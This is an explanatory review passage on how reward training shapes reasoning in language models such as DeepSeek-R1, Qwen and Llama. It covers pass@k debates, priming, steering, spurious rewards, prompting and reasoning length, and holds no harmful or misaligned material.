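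The final R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and still scored lower on GPQA Diamond. The examples had mainly made the model easier to read and more useful for ordinary requests, as intended. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, but DeepSeek wanted R1 to say "I" because users found that more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this lifelike style mainly reflects their own design choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. R1's conversational reasoning is therefore poor evidence that reward training leaves a model's writing human-like, and R1-Zero is the better test of that claim.

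### Drift away from ordinary prose

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happened because the base model's training data were mostly in those two languages. R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and the right format, so mixing languages did not itself lower its score.

The training algorithm did little to keep R1-Zero's writing close to the base model's. GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty could slow a gradual change in style but not stop it from building up over 10,400 training steps.

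For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language, such as English for an English question. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued, while with it the mixing stayed stable. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and programming scores fell slightly.

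The small drop in programming performance has at least two possible explanations. Some steps may be easier to express in one language than in the other, so a model restricted to one may reason less well. Any additional reward may also shift some of the training away from correctness. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and its result for one small model may not apply to R1 itself. Even with this reward, R1 still occasionally mixes languages, according to Nature Asia, and Guo and colleagues add that it may reason and reply in English when a user writes in a third language.

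Mixing languages is a mild departure from human writing, because the words keep their usual meanings and a bilingual reader can follow them. Reasoning would be much harder to follow if reward training gave familiar words new meanings or produced a private shorthand. DeepSeek's measurements don't test for that, and they come from models trained by early 2025. In 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues still considered pretraining the stronger influence on the chain of thought. Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero's unedited reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits of thought allow, but they filtered and rewrote it to be comfortable to read when making the initial examples for R1.

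## Qwen and Llama under the same reward training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a single base model, so its results can't show how much depended on the choice of model. For *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave the same reward training to two small base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

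The problems came from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle requires little mathematical knowledge but usually several attempts. Software chose the numbers and targets at random and gave a reward of 1 for a correct solution, with a bonus of 0.1 for the right format.

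At around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. To find out what had changed, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four behaviours in the answers. The table illustrates these behaviours with examples based on the puzzle above.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result against what the problem requires | 30 + 3 − 4 = 29, which is not 32 |
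| Backtracking | Gives up a failing approach and tries another | 25 × 3 = 75 leads nowhere, so try subtraction |
| Subgoal setting | Picks an intermediate result to aim for | First make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 |
| Backward chaining | Works back from the target | 32 is 8 × 4, so look for an 8 |

Before reward training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times Qwen's size. Qwen's verification and backtracking increased as its score rose, while Llama-3.2-3B showed little of either throughout training. Late in training, Qwen wrote fewer comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried combinations until one worked.

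### Teaching Llama the missing habits

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the four behaviours caused the difference. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's behaviour before its reward training, a step they call priming. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using only certain behaviours, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions at a time.

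| What Llama learned from before reward training | Accuracy after reward training |
|---|---|
| No examples | About 30% |
| Examples with an empty chain of thought | About 30–35% |
| Examples with placeholder text as long as a real solution | About 30–35% |
| Solutions with all four behaviours | Similar to Qwen's or higher |
| Solutions with all four behaviours but only wrong answers | The same as with the solutions above |

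The placeholder text rules out longer answers as the explanation, much as the dots did in the 2022 prompting experiments. The result with wrong answers also resembles a finding from that work, that examples with invalid reasoning steps worked almost as well as valid ones. A Countdown solution that misses its target can still contain correct sums and sensible checks. The examples only had to get Llama to make such attempts, because the reward later reinforces the ones that succeed.

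Reward training strengthened only some of the behaviours that priming had introduced. When Llama had been primed with all four, reward training increased its verification and backtracking but reduced the other two. Priming could also do harm. After fine-tuning on empty chains of thought, Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before.

Because the priming examples were all Countdown solutions, the researchers also tried more general text. They examined 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web pages and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. From one collection, OpenWebMath, they made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages that showed the four behaviours and the other from pages that mostly didn't. Another model, Qwen-2.5-32B, rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. The researchers then continued Llama's pretraining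 on one set or the other before reward training. Llama matched Qwen's performance with the first set but improved little with the second.

This is good evidence that text containing these behaviours can prepare a model to benefit from reward training, but weaker evidence that the human-written pages were responsible. Qwen-2.5-32B was explicitly asked to include the four behaviours when rewriting the first set but not the second, so it may have added some of them itself.

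Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Curriculum*, also found that Llama needed more preparation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 10,000 correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it by reward, first on mathematics and then on a mixture of subjects. The same training barely helped Llama-3.1-8B until they started from its instruction-trained version and moved from medium to hard mathematics problems. Omitting the first two stages lowered the average score by 9.5 points for Llama and 6.2 points for Qwen. Nearly all answers from all the trained models included subgoals, so the use of subgoals can't explain why some models did better than others.

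### More reliable solutions or new ones

Reward training can only reinforce what a model tries, but that leaves open whether it produces solutions that the base model could not have found. Researchers often study this with pass@k at large values of k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994. A tester who sampled 256 answers would almost certainly see a success, even though a single sample would probably fail.

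Since p is unknown, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If one answer in four is correct, for example, half of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by reward. For mathematics they tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, giving both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter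 base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

The researchers also tracked Qwen2.5-7B during reward training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition-level set. The table gives percentages for those problems and for others from Omni-MATH that the model did not train on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
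|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Average accuracy can rise while the number of problems a model can solve falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

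The lists of solved problems also suggest that training mostly made existing solutions more reliable. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

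With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 rarely solved GSM8K problems and for 5 of 6 from AIME. One AIME solution they present as correct shows how hard validity is to judge. The base model finds two errors in its own work, starts again and uses a valid formula, but it gets two sums wrong, writing 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. These mistakes cancel when it subtracts, so it still gets the right answer, 73.

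Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, had a different effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, and the resulting model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reward training stays within what the base model could already do. They think pretraining gives the model successes to learn from but also keeps it from trying anything very different.

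However, whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model had. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@256 is only 2.5%, so most tests of 256 attempts would record the problem as unsolvable. If reward training then raised the success rate to 50%, it would seem to have created an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can solve within a given number of attempts, and no value of k separates the abilities a model has from those it lacks.

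### Results from 2026

Several later experiments support the view that reward training mainly selects existing solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts, and 78% of them within eight. These problems were fairly easy, so the result is weak evidence about the hardest ones that reward training might reach. The study also found that early gains came mostly from better formatting. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests some real improvement in reasoning.

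In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of the small open model OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of reward training described here. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed, and for most of the problems it did. But pass@256 rose almost as much as first-attempt accuracy, whereas in Yue's Omni-MATH experiment it fell. Training may have helped the model here find a few solutions that it previously had almost no chance of finding.

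Other researchers argue that reward training can create abilities by combining familiar steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this with theory and with experiments in which models improve on small tasks they can already solve and can then complete longer ones. A simple calculation shows why this could work. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time and a problem needs 20 independent steps, it solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is under 1%. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the same problem on 12% of attempts.

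Longer training may also help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reward training extended the range of problems that models could solve. Their own method addresses problems the model fails on every attempt, since it can't learn from these through reward training. In each of three rounds, they had the model try each problem 256 times to find problems at or just beyond its reach. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then trained it by reward.

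Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The experiment shows that reward training can build on a few new solutions. But those solutions came from a teacher, so it doesn't show that reward training would have found them by itself.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning rose from near zero early in reward training to clearly positive by the end. The paper interprets these features as reasoning behaviours that training built from scratch. They could also reflect behaviours that the base model was capable of but rarely used.

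A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that the outcome depends on how difficult the problems are for the base model. On problems the model already solves fairly often, reward training mainly makes it more reliable. On problems near the limit of its ability, the same training may produce new behaviour. This accounts for much of the disagreement between studies, which used problems of different difficulty and trained models for different lengths of time.

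### Steering a base model through a solution

If reward training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, a base model should do much better when something else makes those decisions. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* with nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning-trained model made from it.

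The researchers first recorded the reasoning-trained model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers, and averaged them over each sentence it wrote. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes such data using a few recurring features, then grouped the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. Each category corresponds to a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each one, they trained a vector, a list of numbers that can be added to the base model's activations to push it toward that kind of step.

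They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while the reasoning-trained model processes the same text. Whenever the two models predict different next tokens, the autoencoder uses the reasoning-trained model's activations to choose a category, and software adds the matching vector to the base model. The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

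recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning-trained − base).

The table shows the results on MATH-500 for three models made from Qwen2.5-32B, with accuracy in per cent.

| Training of the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning-trained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Solutions written by R1 (R1-Distill) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
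| Reasoning examples, then reward training (QwQ) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, average recovery was about 76% for the four models trained only by reward. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for models trained on another model's solutions. That figure matches the average with QwQ included, but the four models trained only on such solutions average about 8%. The researchers conclude that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas imitation adds new skills or changes existing ones. This agrees with Yue's finding that distillation raises pass@k even with many attempts.

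Control experiments on two of the reward-trained models suggest that the vectors induced particular kinds of step. The complete method recovered about 77% of the difference. Choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the models less accurate than without steering. For the reward-trained models, the software added vectors at only about 5 to 12% of tokens, so it probably wasn't just supplying the answers.

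Still, for the reward-trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, recovery on the two harder tests was only 49 to 60%, so the method missed as much as half of the improvement. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could reflect a failure to find good vectors. All four reward-trained models started from Qwen2.5, which makes the result hard to apply to other model families. A base model such as Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely checked its work or backtracked, would be a more demanding test.

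### Improvement from uninformative rewards

Qwen models can even improve when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its gain in percentage points under each reward.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
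| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo-2 models usually gained little from the wrong-answer and random rewards, and some got worse. A researcher who tested only Qwen might therefore credit a new reward with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced.

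Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a behavior they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a solution as a Python program but doesn't run it. Before reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with uninformative rewards, the model used code in about 90% or more of its answers.

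The model's more frequent use of code explains only some of the gain. If the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, using code 90% of the time would have raised overall accuracy to 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 ≈ 57.6%. That is an increase of about 8 points, compared with the 21.4 that the model gained from random rewards. Even using code every time would have added only 11.5 points.

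The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 conference offers a reason why random rewards have any consistent effect. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. According to the paper, this limit biases training towards whatever the model was already likely to write. Qwen2.5-Math was already likely to reason in code, and its answers were more accurate when it did. The same bias would not have helped models whose most likely habits were less useful.

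Contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's earlier training data, is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found little or no benefit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also found that Qwen's official chat template, like DeepSeek's, greatly lowered the base models' scores, so some of the gain may only be a recovery of accuracy lost to the template. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports a more direct sign of contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On a test free of contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

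Shao's results on newer problems are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards cause Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

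Memorization may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of ordinary pretraining, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens selected for midtraining. The outcomes differed, so the effect of a random reward depends on what the model learned earlier, whether or not that included the test problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination did not affect its own experiments because its training problems do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. That doesn't rule out earlier exposure to the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

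Contamination could also distort the pass@k comparisons. If a base model has memorized a solution but rarely writes it, it may produce that solution within 256 attempts and seem better at reasoning than it is. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B and on programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, so memorized solutions to older tests are unlikely to explain all of their results. Contamination is even less likely to affect the Countdown comparison, because its problems used random numbers.

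Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the more basic objection that many studies of reward training compare the trained model with a base model that performs badly because of its prompt or answer format. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the same base model with few-shot or chain-of-thought prompting, which requires no training.

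## Step-by-step prompts given to reasoning-trained models

In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt roughly quadrupled the GSM8K score of one version of GPT-3. Many newer models write out their steps without the sentence, so adding it helps them much less.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much less step-by-step prompts help reasoning-trained models, using three open models from 2024. Mistral had tuned Mathstral-7B for mathematical reasoning. The other two are general models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does well on reasoning tests, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special training for reasoning. The table gives GSM8K scores as percentages. The last two rows show each model's best result from trials with one to 16 examples.

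| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Solved examples from GSM8K's training set | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Examples the model had solved itself after the same sentence | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

The sentence still added 14 points for Llama, but only 2.3 for each of the other two. Worked examples, the stronger method in 2022, lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues report that Qwen lost about five points, but the 87.6% in the table, also from their results, is only one point below its score with the question alone.

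They explain the losses as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example shows the model that it should write steps, but also makes it imitate a style and an answer format that aren't its own. A model that would have written steps anyway gets only the distraction. The last row supports this explanation, because examples in the model's own style did little or no harm. DeepSeek's researchers had also warned in 2025 that worked examples might impair reasoning models.

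### Why the gain shrinks

One problem in the study asks how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after some has spilled. Mathstral listed its steps and reached the right answer, 15 litres. Llama began with "16 liters", calculated 15 partway through its explanation, and still gave 16 as its final answer. The researchers chose this problem to show the difference, but Llama often writes its steps first. When it doesn't, the step-by-step prompt can make it do so.

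A simple formula shows what this does to the measured gain. Suppose a model writes steps before answering on a share s of questions, with accuracy A when it does and B when it answers immediately. If the sentence makes it write steps every time, the gain is

(1 − s) × (A − B).

If writing out steps raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 90%, a step-by-step prompt adds 70 points when the model never writes steps by default, 7 points when it writes them nine times in ten, and nothing when it always does. The steps themselves add 70 points in all three cases. These figures leave out any effect of the prompt on the quality of the steps, and they depend on the model being equally likely to skip steps on easy and hard questions.

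None of these three models writes chains as long as those of DeepSeek-R1. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that do, using six sets of mathematics problems. DeepSeek had made five of the models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's solutions. Adding the step-by-step instruction or a set of worked examples improved accuracy in 72% of cases. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 10.0% of the AIME 2024 problems when given only the questions, 13.3% with the instruction and 43.3% with five worked examples.

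The starting score is far too low for this to be strong evidence that reasoning models still need prompting. A table in *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), gives DeepSeek's own figure for the 32-billion-parameter model as 72.6%. In Ge's experiment, the models that received only the question often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on MATH problems. On AIME, the largest one averaged 414 reconsiderations per problem, which suggests that some of its answers looped. Something in the set-up seems to have kept the models from reasoning as they normally do, much as DeepSeek's template suppressed Qwen's mathematical ability. The prompts may have partly corrected this, but not reliably, since the sentence lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 36.7% to 3.3%.

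### What the steps are still worth

To find out whether reasoning itself has become less useful, researchers have to compare answers reached through reasoning with answers given without any steps. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) did this for 14 models on 20 datasets. One prompt asked for a chain of thought, and the other told the model to answer immediately. They also checked that the direct answers came early in the output.

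Writing out steps raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH. In about the same period, the step-by-step prompt added only two points for a model that reasoned by default, though the comparison is rough because Pushkin and colleagues used different models.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. Sprague and colleagues also collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024. On average, chain-of-thought prompting added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. In MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output.

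Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. The chain of thought helped mostly with carrying it out, which fits the theory of serial computation. Models did better still when they wrote the plan and passed it to a program that solves equations or logical formulas. These results describe prompted models in 2024 and don't rule out larger gains outside mathematics and logic for models that have since learned through reward which steps are useful.

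If steps matter on only some questions, a model could skip them on the rest. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a proof of concept that uses a model's internal signals to detect when it needs no chain of thought. The model then answers directly, with little loss of accuracy.

### Switching the reasoning off

Newer models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 have a "thinking mode" that users can turn off, but the model still reasons in its visible answer. Comparing the two modes therefore shows the effect of a shorter or longer chain of thought, rather than performance without one. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split Qwen3's answers to mathematics problems into steps at each blank line. The chains had dozens of steps, sometimes more than 100, with thinking mode off, and hundreds, sometimes more than 1,000, with it on.

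Reasoning-trained models can keep reasoning even when told not to. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, told several models to stop reasoning and give only an answer. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions kept reasoning, and Wu had to leave it out of that experiment. Researchers testing what a reasoning-trained model can do without steps therefore need to check that its output contains none.

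Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps by ensuring that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins, which seems to make the steps in the response less important. They cut off a model's answer after each step and had the model complete it 50 times from that point. The value of the partial answer is the fraction of completions that ended correctly. With thinking mode off, 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers had a value reliably above one half from the first step onwards, compared with 61% with it on.

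However, all 50 completions include the reasoning that comes after the cut. If a model needs 300 steps to solve a problem but nearly always gets them right, the value is high at the first step, even though the model could not have answered at that point. The 61% therefore measures how reliably the model solves a problem by reasoning. The researchers also dropped answers of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of those written in thinking mode. Long answers tend to come from hard problems, so the 61% may be somewhat too high.

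### Effort settings and token budgets

Users rarely need to ask a reasoning-trained model to reason, but they may want to control how long it does so. An effort setting lets them choose a level, such as low or high. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models plan tasks at low effort and carry them out at high effort. A token budget instead limits the number of tokens. The limit in that study was 131,072 tokens per answer to a mathematics or programming problem.

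Muennighoff and colleagues compared several ways of setting the length of the reasoning, using their model s1-32B. A user can write the limit into the prompt, or software can enforce it. When the model reaches an enforced limit, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and the model has to give its best answer so far. The table shows how often each method kept the model within the intended length, and each method's best score on AIME 2024.

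| Method | Test runs within the intended length | Best AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Software enforces the length | 5 of 5 | 56.7 |
| Prompt gives a maximum number of tokens | 2 of 5 | 40.0 |
| Prompt gives a maximum number of steps | 3 of 5 | 36.7 |
| Prompt asks for short or long thinking | 1 of 2 | 36.7 |

The model couldn't count its own tokens reliably, even after training. When the prompt limited the number of steps, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total length hardly changed. A general request to think for a long time did increase both the length and the accuracy of its answers. Of these methods, that request is the closest to both an effort setting and the old trigger phrase. Its low score in the table is weak evidence about commercial effort settings, because a developer can train a model to respond to each level.

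Wu gradually lowered an enforced token limit for four models, two of which had learned from long reasoning examples and two of which had not. All four became less accurate, because each reduction cut off the reasoning on some problems that needed more steps. The models that write short solutions began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. The s1 model could still answer correctly with a third of its usual output, since long chains often repeat themselves or solve the problem twice.

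### Forcing a model to continue

Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised the AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Only 53.6% of the example solutions were correct, which recalls the Countdown experiment, where Llama learned useful habits from wrong solutions. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining and that the examples only activated the ability.

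Software made s1 reason for longer by blocking the end marker whenever the model was about to end its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". The model then continued from there. In one case, s1 first counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

"Wait" is a trigger phrase placed in the middle of an answer. People tend to write it just before they correct themselves, so on the selection reading of 2022 it should make a correction more likely. The measured effect is consistent with that but too small to establish it. With two forced continuations, "Wait" raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and adding no word all left it at 50.0%.

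More continuations raised s1's score to 56.7%, again a gain of one problem. The score stopped rising after about six continuations, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Wu argues that most of the reported relation between length and accuracy came from cutting answers short rather than extending them. The table shows the results, averaged over repeated runs, of Wu adding "Wait" to four models' finished answers on AIME 2024.

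| Model | First answer (%) | After one "Wait" (%) | After two (%) | Final answer unchanged by the first "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's solutions | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

The most capable reasoner of the four gained nothing, perhaps because it had already done whatever checking it could before it stopped. Wu also resent each model its whole conversation instead of extending its reasoning before it answered, so this isn't an exact repeat of the s1 procedure.

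Prompting a model to keep reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. One model, asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, first chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after another "Wait". A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell when to stop.

Yang and colleagues put this risk into a formula. If p is the accuracy of a model's first answers, r the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

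(1 − p) × r − p × d.

Revision therefore helps only when p, the accuracy of the first answers, is below r / (r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and d is the share of right answers it spoils. If r is 20% and d is 5%, revision helps a model whose first answers are less than 80% accurate and harms one that does better. With the same r and d, revision can be worth using on hard problems but not on easy ones.

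Their experiments, published in October 2026, tried this with current reasoning models. Each model criticized its first answer and revised it if it found a fault, with up to four times the usual token budget. On 60 competition problems, this raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 76.7% to 80.0% and lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's from 51.7% to 50.0%. These are differences of two problems and one problem, and the researchers ran each test only once. DeepSeek's model reached 86.7% when it wrote three separate answers and chose between them. On tasks in simulated apps, where the model can't simply undo a mistaken action, reviewing its work every two turns reduced its success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%.

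### Content and length

Long reasoning is sometimes wasteful. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten it, gives the example of asking which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. The reasoning model QwQ-32B took 19 seconds to answer correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 took 42.

Longer answers can even seem to reduce accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues had s1 answer each AIME problem repeatedly until an answer came in under a chosen token limit. Accuracy fell as the limit rose from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. They attribute this to the model writing short answers when it finds the right approach immediately and long ones when it makes mistakes and has to backtrack. If so, an answer's length depends partly on how well the attempt went, and comparing long answers with short ones can't show the effect of extra length.

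Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate the effect of an answer's length from that of its plan. They had each of 25 models answer the same question many times, then paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so that it couldn't compare results. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, longer answers were less accurate overall, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy, but this relation almost disappeared when the plan was the same.

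The next table gives the longer answers' advantage on MATH-500 in percentage points. The researchers repeated the test with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to see whether the result depended on the choice of judge.

| Models | Advantage, first judge | Advantage, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models trained on R1's solutions | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning-trained models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
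| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For most reasoning-trained models, using more words for the same plan made almost no difference. The small gain for DeepSeek's models seems to be specific to them, because other developers' models with the same starting model, teacher and training recipe didn't show it. For models without reasoning training, whether extra words helped or hurt depends on the judge, though some did gain from longer answers on GSM8K.

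Wang and Reid then had a language model label what the longer answer in each pair added, without telling it which answer was correct. Restating or elaborating a point was no more common when the longer answer was correct than when the shorter one was. Checking a result was more common when the longer answer was correct, both for DeepSeek's models and for the other reasoning-trained ones.

A second experiment compared short and long rewrites of chains of thought that contained the same facts, operations and intermediate results. The model received each chain with the numbers hidden and had to give the answer. The long versions usually helped by 1 to 4 points, depending on which model had rewritten the chains. Their advantage grew on arithmetic problems with every number hidden, but filler text of the same length gave none of this advantage. This agrees with the 2022 finding that a row of dots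 did not help LaMDA.

These results concern different ways of writing out the same plan. They don't cover chains that are long because the model gave up on one approach and found a better one, which may well be where long reasoning helps most. The theory of serial computation also doesn't predict that extra words help by themselves.

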